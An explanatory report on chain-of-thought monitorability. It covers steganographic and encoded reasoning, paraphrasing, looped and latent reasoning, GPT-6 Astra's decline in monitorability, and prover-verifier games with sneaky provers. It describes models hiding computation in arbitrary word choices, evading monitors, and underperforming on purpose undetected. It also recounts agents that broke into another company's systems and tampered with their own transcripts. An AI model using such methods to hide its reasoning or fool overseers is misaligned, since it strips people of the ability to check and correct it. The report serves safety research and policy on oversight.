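steganographic gap = accuracy gained by the suspected model − accuracy gained by the trusted model

In one test, models trained to use codewords tracked a coin through a series of flips. Their text raised the accuracy of a model that knew the codewords by 52 percentage points, but raised an ordinary model's by only about 4, a gap of 48 points. The gap was zero or negative for loan summaries whose tone revealed the decision, because any capable model could pick up on the tone.

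The result depends on the trusted model. In the coin test, it had to answer at once. When it could reason for longer about text with a simpler set of codewords, it often worked out the codewords and the gap shrank. The measure also depends on the question asked, and would miss hidden content that affects behaviour only later.

### Substitutes for penalized words

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalized small models during training for using particular strings that would normally appear in their reasoning. The models learned to write substitutes. In a multiplication task, the researchers eventually penalized about 70 terms, and the model still used a substitute that wasn't on the list.

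In the coin task, the model used the substitutes to reason. When the researchers started its reasoning with a fixed substitute, regardless of the coin's state, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing. Starting it with neutral text had no effect. In a third task, about what characters in a story believed, penalizing some characters' names led the model to disguise names it had never seen in training. The behaviour was sometimes hard to produce, and only one of three runs in the main coin experiment succeeded.

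Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if a given monitor can't detect it and the model needs the specific tokens it wrote. Their monitor only searched for listed strings, so replacing one with a synonym can count as steganography under this definition. Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning was still legible and not hidden in text about something else. A person who watched the model track a coin with unfamiliar labels would soon understand what it was doing. Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had already defined steganography to exclude the mere reuse of words in a constructed language.

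If an overseer reads the text, the objection is convincing and the result is closer to a mild form of encoded reasoning. But the experiment shows that a model can satisfy a penalty on its text while continuing the same computation in that text, which OpenAI's work on concealed cheating did not show.

### Carrying a message and computing with it

A sender with a 40-bit message knows the whole message from the start and only has to put one bit into each sentence. A model computing through the same 40 choices has to do more at each step: recover its last result from what it has written, work out the next one, hide it, and still write a sensible sentence about something else. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is fitting all of this into one forward pass, but they did not test this.

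Earlier evidence suggested that models could hide a single step of reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to disguise one intermediate result, which it needed to work out a user's political views. Its answers then matched those views 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a model trained to answer directly. The researchers had supplied the code it used to disguise the result, and two of the six training runs failed.

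Schulz and colleagues tested longer computations. They had a model answer an ordinary question while updating a hidden result, such as a running total, and recording each update in its answer. They switched off the model's separate reasoning text so that its control over that text, which the next section discusses, would not affect the results. A second model judged whether the answers looked suspicious.

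Eight leading models first received an explanation of the task and some examples. Several could hide a given message accurately and without arousing suspicion, but essentially none could do the same with a computation. The first few hidden results were usually right, and the rest were no better than chance. The models had probably worked out the early results internally and then hidden them in the text as messages. On a harder task, following a ball under five cups through a series of moves, disguised reasoning didn't raise any model's accuracy above what it achieved with no written reasoning. GPT-5.5's accuracy did improve when it could reason in undisguised gibberish.

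Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and hidden messaging within about 100 steps. After 760 steps of training on steganographic reasoning, it still recorded only 69% of the results correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also trained models directly on correct examples, so the models did not have to discover the method themselves. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy.

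| Model | Running total: message | Running total: reasoning | Ball and cups: message | Ball and cups: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
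| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. When models learned steganographic reasoning at all, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training as they did to learn messaging.

The results changed when the visible task was a packing puzzle, in which the model tries several selections of items and keeps the best. The choice of which selections to try is largely arbitrary, so it can carry information without making the visible task harder. Of nine models, only GPT-5.5 managed this from instructions and examples. It got the hidden answer right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it wrote no working. The Qwen model learned to do it perfectly in about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. A Qwen model about ten times larger succeeded even when its training rewarded only the final hidden answer, though the researchers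 had told it which code to use.

To test whether the models used their hidden reasoning, Schulz and colleagues changed one result recorded in it. The models trained on the puzzle by reinforcement learning carried the error forward, as expected if they were reading the text back. The researchers consider this good but inconclusive evidence, because the change also put the models in an unfamiliar situation.

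The researchers taught the behaviour deliberately and used simple calculations, so ordinary training would probably produce it less readily. But the results don't set a firm upper limit, because the researchers trained only small and mid-sized models and tested the leading models as of July 2026 only with instructions and examples. In both the prompting and the final-answer experiments on the puzzle, only the more capable model succeeded. According to the paper, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a deployed model. But the records of AI agents at work contain many arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices.

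### Rewriting the text

An overseer who can't find hidden information may still be able to destroy it. In paraphrasing, a trusted model rewrites the text so that it keeps its meaning but loses its exact wording. Suppose a paraphraser chooses again at random between the two wordings in half of the letter's 40 sentences, and the receiver doesn't know which half. Each bit then has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the capacity falls to

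40 × (1 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75) ≈ 7.5 bits

If the paraphraser does this in 90% of the sentences, only about 0.3 bits remain.

Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing against several methods of hiding messages. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite answers by the stronger GPT-4, because a trusted paraphraser has to be too weak to hide messages itself. Paraphrasing almost always left fewer than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. It barely reduced the quality of reasoning on math problems, but it lowered scores for answers to general instructions by 8%. At 2023 prices, it added about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4 and about 50% to the waiting time.

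A paraphraser has to keep choices that affect the meaning, and these can carry hidden information too. It may be unable to replace an unusual example with an equally good one, or to tell whether it can safely swap two steps in a program. Paraphrasing probably works poorly on the packing puzzle for the same reason, because a faithful paraphrase would have to report which selections the model tried, and those selections contain the hidden results.

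Paraphrasing can also test whether a model depends on information hidden in its wording, since rewriting its reasoning should then make its answers worse. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found no sign that such information was an important source of accuracy. Roger's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) used 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger trained one copy of the underlying model on the originals and another on paraphrases, and the two were almost equally accurate. Assuming that paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of any code hidden in the text, Roger estimated that hidden reasoning added at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with more than 50 from having any written reasoning. Anthropic reports that paraphrasing did not make Mythos Preview worse at mathematics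 either.

Paraphrasing the reasoning while the model is still producing it would be a more direct test, but a drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret. In Roger's preliminary experiments, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered accuracy by 7%, even without any paraphrasing.

The reassuring results have limits as well. Anwar and colleagues note that some codes survive paraphrasing, and that a newly trained copy may fail to learn a code that the original model used. The paraphraser could also cause a false alarm by deleting a legitimate step. The tests used mathematics problems, where a model has little reason to hide its reasoning, so they give only weak evidence about how it would behave under pressure to do so.

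Anwar and colleagues also used paraphrasing to reveal hidden information. They trained a paraphraser to reduce the steganographic gap on the coin task and penalized it for changing the suspected model's answers. Destroying the information would have changed those answers, so the paraphraser had to make it readable instead. The gap almost disappeared, mainly because the trusted model could now use the text.

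## Does written reasoning reveal less as models grow stronger?

A model that can't disguise its reasoning may not need to write it down. Chains of thought reveal a model's reasoning largely because a network can take only a limited number of steps before it has to write something. Stronger models can do more reasoning within that limit, and developers can also build networks that take more steps before writing.

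### Why some reasoning has to be written

Emmons and colleagues set out the necessity argument in 2025, before developing their scores for legibility and coverage. If a task needs more consecutive steps than an ordinary language model can take in one forward pass, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from it in a later pass.

Suppose a task needs T consecutive steps and the network can manage D of them in one pass. The model must then write at least

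⌈T / D⌉ − 1

intermediate results, where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, take a number, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeat this 300 times. Cryptographers build puzzles from this calculation because nobody knows a general way to skip steps. A network that could do 100 rounds in a pass would have to write down at least two results along the way, and one that could do 150 would have to write only one.

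The formula shows that the argument guarantees little, since the overseer in this example might see only two of the 299 intermediate results. The guarantee also depends on how many consecutive steps a task needs, which is different from how difficult it is. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 consecutive additions, but adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on takes only 10 rounds. A model that learns the second method needs far less depth, and a model that remembers the answer needs almost none. Two networks with the same limit can therefore differ greatly in what they can do without writing. For most real tasks, including harmful ones, nobody knows the minimum number of steps.

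### How looping and latent reasoning loosen the limit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) put an upper bound on a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations it can run without passing through readable text.

The bound follows from the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. Each layer uses results from the layer below, for the current token and for earlier ones. A result can reach a later token inside the network only by moving up a layer. After the top layer, the only way back to the bottom is through a written token. In a model with L layers and c successive operations per layer, the longest chain of operations without a written token is therefore at most about c × L, however many tokens the model writes. Anyone can calculate this limit from the design alone, but a trained network may use much less depth.

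Two design changes raise the bound by very different amounts. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same text through some of its layers several times before it picks a token. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state directly into the next step, so it never has to put intermediate results into words. In the table, each layer counts as one operation.

| Design | Longest unwritten chain | With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens |
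|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L | 100 |
| Looped transformer that runs every layer r times per token | r × L | 200 if r = 2 |
| Latent reasoning that carries the state through n tokens | n × L | 100,000 |

Looping a few times is much like adding layers, and the model still has to write to solve long problems. With unrestricted latent reasoning, the chain of unwritten steps can grow for as long as the model runs, so an overseer can no longer rely on the necessity argument. People often call both designs "neuralese", a nickname for thinking in a network's internal numbers instead of in language. The shared name makes the looped version sound more drastic than it usually is.

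*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) explains looping for a general audience. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and several recent open models use it, according to a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*.

### Reassuring results up to March 2026

OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* appeared in December 2025 and gave little sign of decline. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post about the same work, introduces its tests. In some, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and a monitor has to work out whether the change affected the model's behaviour. In others, the monitor has to identify the method the model used, or predict whether the result has some property, such as cheating. The score multiplies two rates:

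score = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it clears

A monitor that flags 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.855, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

Models were generally easier for GPT-5 Thinking to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce their monitorability scores. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026) found that monitorability can even improve early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

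In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure CoT controllability, or how well a model can obey instructions about what its chain of thought may contain. Each task combines a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words, or add a given word to every sentence. A model that can't keep a banned word out of its reasoning may also be unable to keep out a plan to cheat.

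The 13 models in the study were very bad at following instructions about their chains of thought. The leading ones obeyed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for instructions about its answers. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, but kept breaking it. They did slightly better when told they were being monitored. Searching for better prompts improved control somewhat, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instructions.

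Control was better in larger models and worse when models reasoned for longer. Part of the effect of length is simple arithmetic. If a model breaks a rule in a fraction s of its sentences, and each sentence is independent, the chance of getting through n sentences without a slip is

(1 − s)ⁿ

If a model slips in 1% of sentences, it obeys throughout 50 sentences about 60% of the time, but throughout 500 sentences less than 1% of the time. A model can therefore score low on long reasoning even when it controls each sentence quite well.

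The tests also measure obedience to a user, but an overseer worries about a model that hides something for its own reasons. OpenAI called controllability a practical proxy and treated it as an early warning. Its researchers did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol and less likely to violate security and safety restrictions.

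The post *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes the longer system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model. The card compares chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. The last column of the table applies the formula above, assuming 50 sentences, to show what the scores might mean for each sentence.

| Model | Chains of thought that obeyed the instruction | Implied slips per sentence |
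|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.0% |

On this rough model, the slip rate fell by about half and then by almost three quarters. The improvement looks less sudden than in the middle column, but it is still large. As the post points out, comparing equal lengths may understate the change because Astra can fit the same work into fewer tokens.

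Astra's chains of thought were often shorter, and some were empty or nearly so. OpenAI, quoted in The Stack, said they often omitted or weakened the evidence that a monitor needs. Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately when it knew about a monitor and was doing something bad, which greater efficiency alone shouldn't cause. On several tests where a model has little reason to hide anything, it remained about as easy to monitor as Sol. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning easier or harder to monitor, it could make monitoring harder but apparently not easier.

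Tomek Korbak of OpenAI stressed that monitors still worked reliably when they could see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI uses this arrangement in practice, which limits how far the other results apply to Astra's users. Seeing actions helps less in explaining why a model did badly on a test, because a model that fails on purpose can act exactly like one that lacks the ability.

### Harder problems without written working

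The UK's AI Security Institute measured no-CoT capability, which is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. It gave models mathematics problems and expressed the difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. Its estimate for Astra in September was about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the figure expected from Astra's general ability at 5 to 9 minutes.

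On December 2, Taylor and colleagues published the institute's fuller report. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed at most about 6. In September, the institute had warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate because a model can recall an answer without working it out. That is a serious possibility, but even a third of the estimate, about 13 minutes, would be more than double the previous best.

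These are minutes of human effort, so they don't measure how many consecutive steps the model took. A student may spend much of the time on approaches that fail, and a network that recognizes the right approach at once can skip them. The result is still a problem for overseers, because the necessity argument applies only to tasks the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. If the model can do more tasks without writing, more of its written reasoning becomes optional.

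The institute also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked. They still struggled to do this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, as one would expect if slips accumulate. At a slip rate of 1% per sentence, the chance of writing 1,000 sentences without a slip is less than one in 20,000. 凤凰网 notes that the finding applies to models under explicit instructions, and that the institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

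### The argument over Astra's architecture

Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth and would therefore reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI's safety overview does not mention the architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI researchers criticized The Information for causing undue alarm, saying the company had limited the recurrence to keep the reasoning legible.

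Before the system card came out, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt's main concern was that if some looping improves performance, more of it may improve performance further, until the model does nearly all its reasoning internally. Greenblatt had recently helped investigate an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, though the agents had also tampered with their own transcripts. With extensive hidden reasoning, the agents might have invented a consistent false story without leaving any sign of planning it.

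After the release, Greenblatt said the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" (quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had replied within hours of the original report that the computational depth of its frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He feared that competitors would abandon readable reasoning because they wrongly believed OpenAI had already done so. His answer reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, now said the increase in opaque serial depth appeared minor.

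A factor of two is small compared with what latent reasoning could add, so the strongest fears about Astra are hard to justify. In the squaring example, a network that manages 100 rounds per pass would have to write at least 99 intermediate results to complete 10,000 rounds. With twice the depth, it would still have to write at least 49.

But Astra's no-CoT capability, measured by problem difficulty, rose by much more than a factor of two. Either looping helped more than the step count suggests, or most of the gain came from something else. Korbak attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architectural changes or direct pressure on the chain of thought.

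Raschka also doubts that looping caused the shorter reasoning. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and recheck their work less, so they need fewer tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is less interpretable. This is a good explanation of shorter reasoning in general, but it doesn't account for Astra's better control at equal lengths or for the extra shortening when the model was misbehaving under observation.

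*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but argues that something else must have contributed, because the drop is too far from the earlier trend. Looping may have had a larger effect than OpenAI believes, developers may have accidentally put pressure on the reasoning, as Anthropic did, or newer training text may contain many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought. There is no direct evidence that any of these mattered much, and one unusual model is a weak basis for choosing among them.

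The cause matters because a developer can undo a training error or remove a loop. But if the decline comes from ability alone, the developer may have to choose between a stronger model and one that writes down more of its reasoning. The post's author therefore hopes OpenAI is wrong.

### Does necessary writing reveal bad intentions?

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could carry out hidden reasoning inside unrelated text. In one test, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while working on a separate task. It succeeded, but a monitor that had access to everything and checked for irrelevant mathematics always detected it. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

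*Astra is hard to monitor* objects with the example of someone plotting a revolution who knows the secret police will read their notebook. They can't write down the plot, but they can write down train schedules and egg prices, which look innocent but may help with the plot.

The objection is strong because it doesn't require the model to write in a secret code. The necessity argument shows that a long computation has to leave intermediate results in the text, but those results need not look suspicious. In OpenAI's test, the hidden task was mathematics that didn't belong there, so any trace of it exposed the model. A harmful plan is harder to detect when an honest task would need the same steps. If someone asks an agent to tidy up a company's servers, a list of the servers and their contents is ordinary working material, but it would be just as useful for stealing the data.

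The model must still connect the innocent-looking notes to its plan without writing the connections down, and a complicated plan has more connections to track. How much this protects an overseer depends on how well the model can reason without a chain of thought.

### What prediction and reinforcement learning change

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) conceded in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". The essay also calls such monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether alignment carries over to new situations. It gives three reasons for the decline. Models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes them much smarter even without written reasoning. And reasoning now blends with messages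 to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself alone.

In November, OpenAI published evidence for part of this account. Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, and base models (models that have had only pretraining) with lower perplexity were more capable without a chain of thought (CoT). Some architectural changes also raised no-CoT capability.

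The link probably exists because people often write down results without showing the steps. To predict what follows "17 × 23 =", a model must multiply the numbers in a single pass or have memorized the answer. Raising the probability of "391" from 10% to 50% reduces the loss from 2.3 to 0.7 nats, so pretraining rewards the model for learning to multiply without writing out the steps. If this is right, ordinary progress in pretraining makes written reasoning less necessary, even without changes to the architecture or training pressure on the reasoning text.

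The November study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. In March, OpenAI had instead found that controllability fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math. In September, Korbak reported that controllability had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier OpenAI models.

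These results are consistent if the effect depends on what the training rewards. The OLMo model trained on mathematics, where nothing rewards following instructions about wording, so the skill could easily fade. An agent rewarded for careful messages to people and other agents practices controlling what it writes, and may carry that skill into its reasoning. This would fit Pachocki's point about blended reasoning. Size may also matter, since OLMo has seven billion weights and the March study found better control in larger models. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did little harm, but it measured something different, namely what a monitor could detect in models that mostly weren't trying to hide anything.

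Korbak also found that controllability and no-CoT capability were strongly correlated across several generations of models. That makes sense if a model can more easily reword or omit a sentence it doesn't need for its calculation. The two warning signs may partly measure the same change, so an overseer shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

### Proposals for disclosure

Greenblatt and Pachocki had already agreed on what developers should publish when they both signed the joint paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in July 2025. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and their limitations in system cards, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. The Frontier Model Forum recommended similar reporting in January 2026. OpenAI has included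 controllability in its system cards since GPT-5.4 Thinking, so outsiders could see how sharply it rose with Astra.

Davies and Bearman want developers to give third parties access to chains of thought and to report four indicators: whether the reasoning is in natural language, whether it is faithful, how much misbehaviour a monitor catches, and how much better monitoring works with the reasoning than with actions alone. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose and found that none reported all four.

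draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks every leading developer to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the difficulty of the problems they can solve without writing, as OpenAI has done. This would help to settle whether Astra was unusual. If other companies' models follow the same curve, greater ability is probably enough to explain the decline, and a model far above the curve would suggest a change in architecture or training.

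None of these figures directly reveals the architecture. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is hard for outsiders to use because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth either. A developer could report an upper bound on opaque serial depth without revealing much else about the design, and an auditor with access could check it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories, including OpenAI, to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But TNW points out that only inputs and outputs remain when a model stops putting its reasoning into text.

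Pachocki would go beyond disclosure and have outside auditors, governments or international bodies enforce mandatory safety standards for continued development. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI commits not to accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes. *Astra is hard to monitor* welcomes the commitment but calls it too vague, and asks OpenAI to specify the limit so that other companies have an example to follow.

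## What does it cost to make answers that a weaker reader can check?

To monitor a chain of thought, an overseer needs text that reflects how the model reached its answer. A more modest aim is an answer that the reader can check without knowing how the model found it. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 391 is 17 × 23. Checking is harder when the reader is weaker than the model, because a strong model may be able to make a wrong solution look right.

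In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write checkable solutions to mathematics problems. They used a prover-verifier game, an idea that Cem Anil and colleagues had applied to machine learning in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is told either to be helpful, which means trying to write correct solutions that the verifier will accept, or to be sneaky, which means trying to get wrong ones accepted. The verifier sees one solution at a time, unlike the judge of a debate, who hears two opponents.

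### Completeness and soundness

Let π(x) be the prover's solution to problem x, and v(x, z) the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). A solution is checkable in the sense that Kirchner and colleagues use if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: for every problem x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ of the same kind, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

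A verifier that rejects every answer is sound but useless. A verifier that accepts every answer is also useless, because it lets wrong answers through. The phrase "of the same kind" limits the attackers to models like the prover, because the aim is to decide whether to trust that kind of model.

The researchers proved that if a prover could be any function, the two conditions would be achievable exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover gives its best response. This guarantee does not extend to real networks, so the researchers aimed for high success rates against a limited set of attacks.

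"Correct" here means only that the final answer matches the known one. A solution that reaches the right answer despite a faulty step therefore counts as correct, and training does not directly teach the verifier to reject it.

### One round of training

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) used problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, plus 100,000 more generated by ChatGPT. Half the problems were used to train the verifier and the other half to train the prover. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had some earlier training on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. The prover had about 1,000 times as much pretraining compute as the verifier.

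Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier goes back to its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover also goes back to its original weights and learns by reinforcement learning against this verifier, which no longer changes. It gets a random role for each problem.
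3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Solutions from this prover then join the next verifier's examples, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

The most successful reward used the relative score V′, which is a solution's score minus the average for its batch. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1 in either case. For an invented batch of four solutions, this gives:

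| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Wrong but convincing | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −4 | −1 | −1 |

A model in the helpful role gets no more reward for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow than for an obviously wrong one. This pressure toward legibility could lower accuracy if some problems are easier to solve in ways the verifier can't follow.

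A reward that put correctness ahead of being convincing worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and that the father is 5 × 15 = 75. The round 3 arithmetic is right, but a reader has to go back to the problem to notice that the first 5 should be a 3.

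The verifier's size relative to the prover also matters. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack by new sneaky provers trained to fool it. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Poor training settings may have contributed to these failures, but a verifier that is too weak may also be unable to check anything, and one as strong as the prover probably has little need for solutions written for a weaker reader.

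### What people could check

The verifier stands in for a person, so the researchers tested whether people also found the solutions easier to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training.

Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking its solutions as when checking less optimized ones. But by the end of the game, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as the starting model's, and the helpful prover was much more accurate.

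In OpenAI's prover-verifier game, the prover trained to give answers that a weaker reader can check was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% and 80%. This loss of 20 percentage points is called the legibility tax.

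Training for correctness alone made solutions harder to check because, as with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the reward did not depend on the text before the answer. The prover began to solve each problem in several ways, perhaps because a second method can catch a mistake in the first. This made the solutions longer and so harder for a person to check in 45 seconds. Later in training, the text became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People's accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a checker is most useful.

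The people took no part in the training, so their results are good evidence that writing for a weak model can also help a human reader make quick judgements of school mathematics. There is less evidence about deliberately misleading solutions. In a pilot study, people seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on, but there were only ten of them and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The researchers also used the pilot to test a version of the game without roles, which rewarded any solution the verifier liked. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly.

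Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the legibility tax, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggest letting one model reason without having to be readable and training another to turn the result into a readable solution.

### Translating a finished solution

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution s, then writes a new solution τ(s) for the verifier. A sneaky translator τ′ tries to get a wrong answer accepted. It also sees the correct answer y, so it knows which answer to avoid without solving the problem.

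Training the translators maximizes

½ E[ r( v(τ(s)), same ) + r( v(τ′(s, y)), wrong ) ]

Here "same" is 1 if the translation gives the solver's answer and 0 otherwise, and "wrong" is 1 if the sneaky translation's answer differs from y. The reward r is higher for any output that meets its condition than for any that doesn't, and among those that do, r rises with the verifier's score. The verifier learns to separate right answers from wrong ones, as before.

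Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. This is much weaker than requiring faithfulness to the solver's computation, since a translation can keep the answer while replacing all the reasoning. They also removed correctness from the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept translations whose answers are correct, but the translator isn't responsible for the solver's mistakes.

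The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The researchers tested them on 1,024 problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy fell by about one problem. This was almost guaranteed, because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. It is unclear how much easier the solutions became to check. Kim and Lee did not test this with people, though they observed that translations generally became shorter and better structured. The verifier was about a fifth of the translator's size but came from a newer family of models, so it may not have been a much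 weaker reader.

One of their examples shows why a shorter solution isn't always easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the translator works out 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator works out the same two numbers but answers 126. The reader has to do the addition to tell which answer is right.

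The translator also has to argue for the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the test. Kim and Lee adjusted the reward to discourage convincing arguments for these answers, but did not fully reverse the incentive, because an above-average argument still earned more than a below-average one. A translation that scored below the average for its group of four earned −2, while one that scored above average earned minus its normalized score, which can't be lower than about −1.73 in a group that size. Users have to rely on the verifier to reject convincing arguments for wrong answers, and the accuracy figures don't show how often it did.

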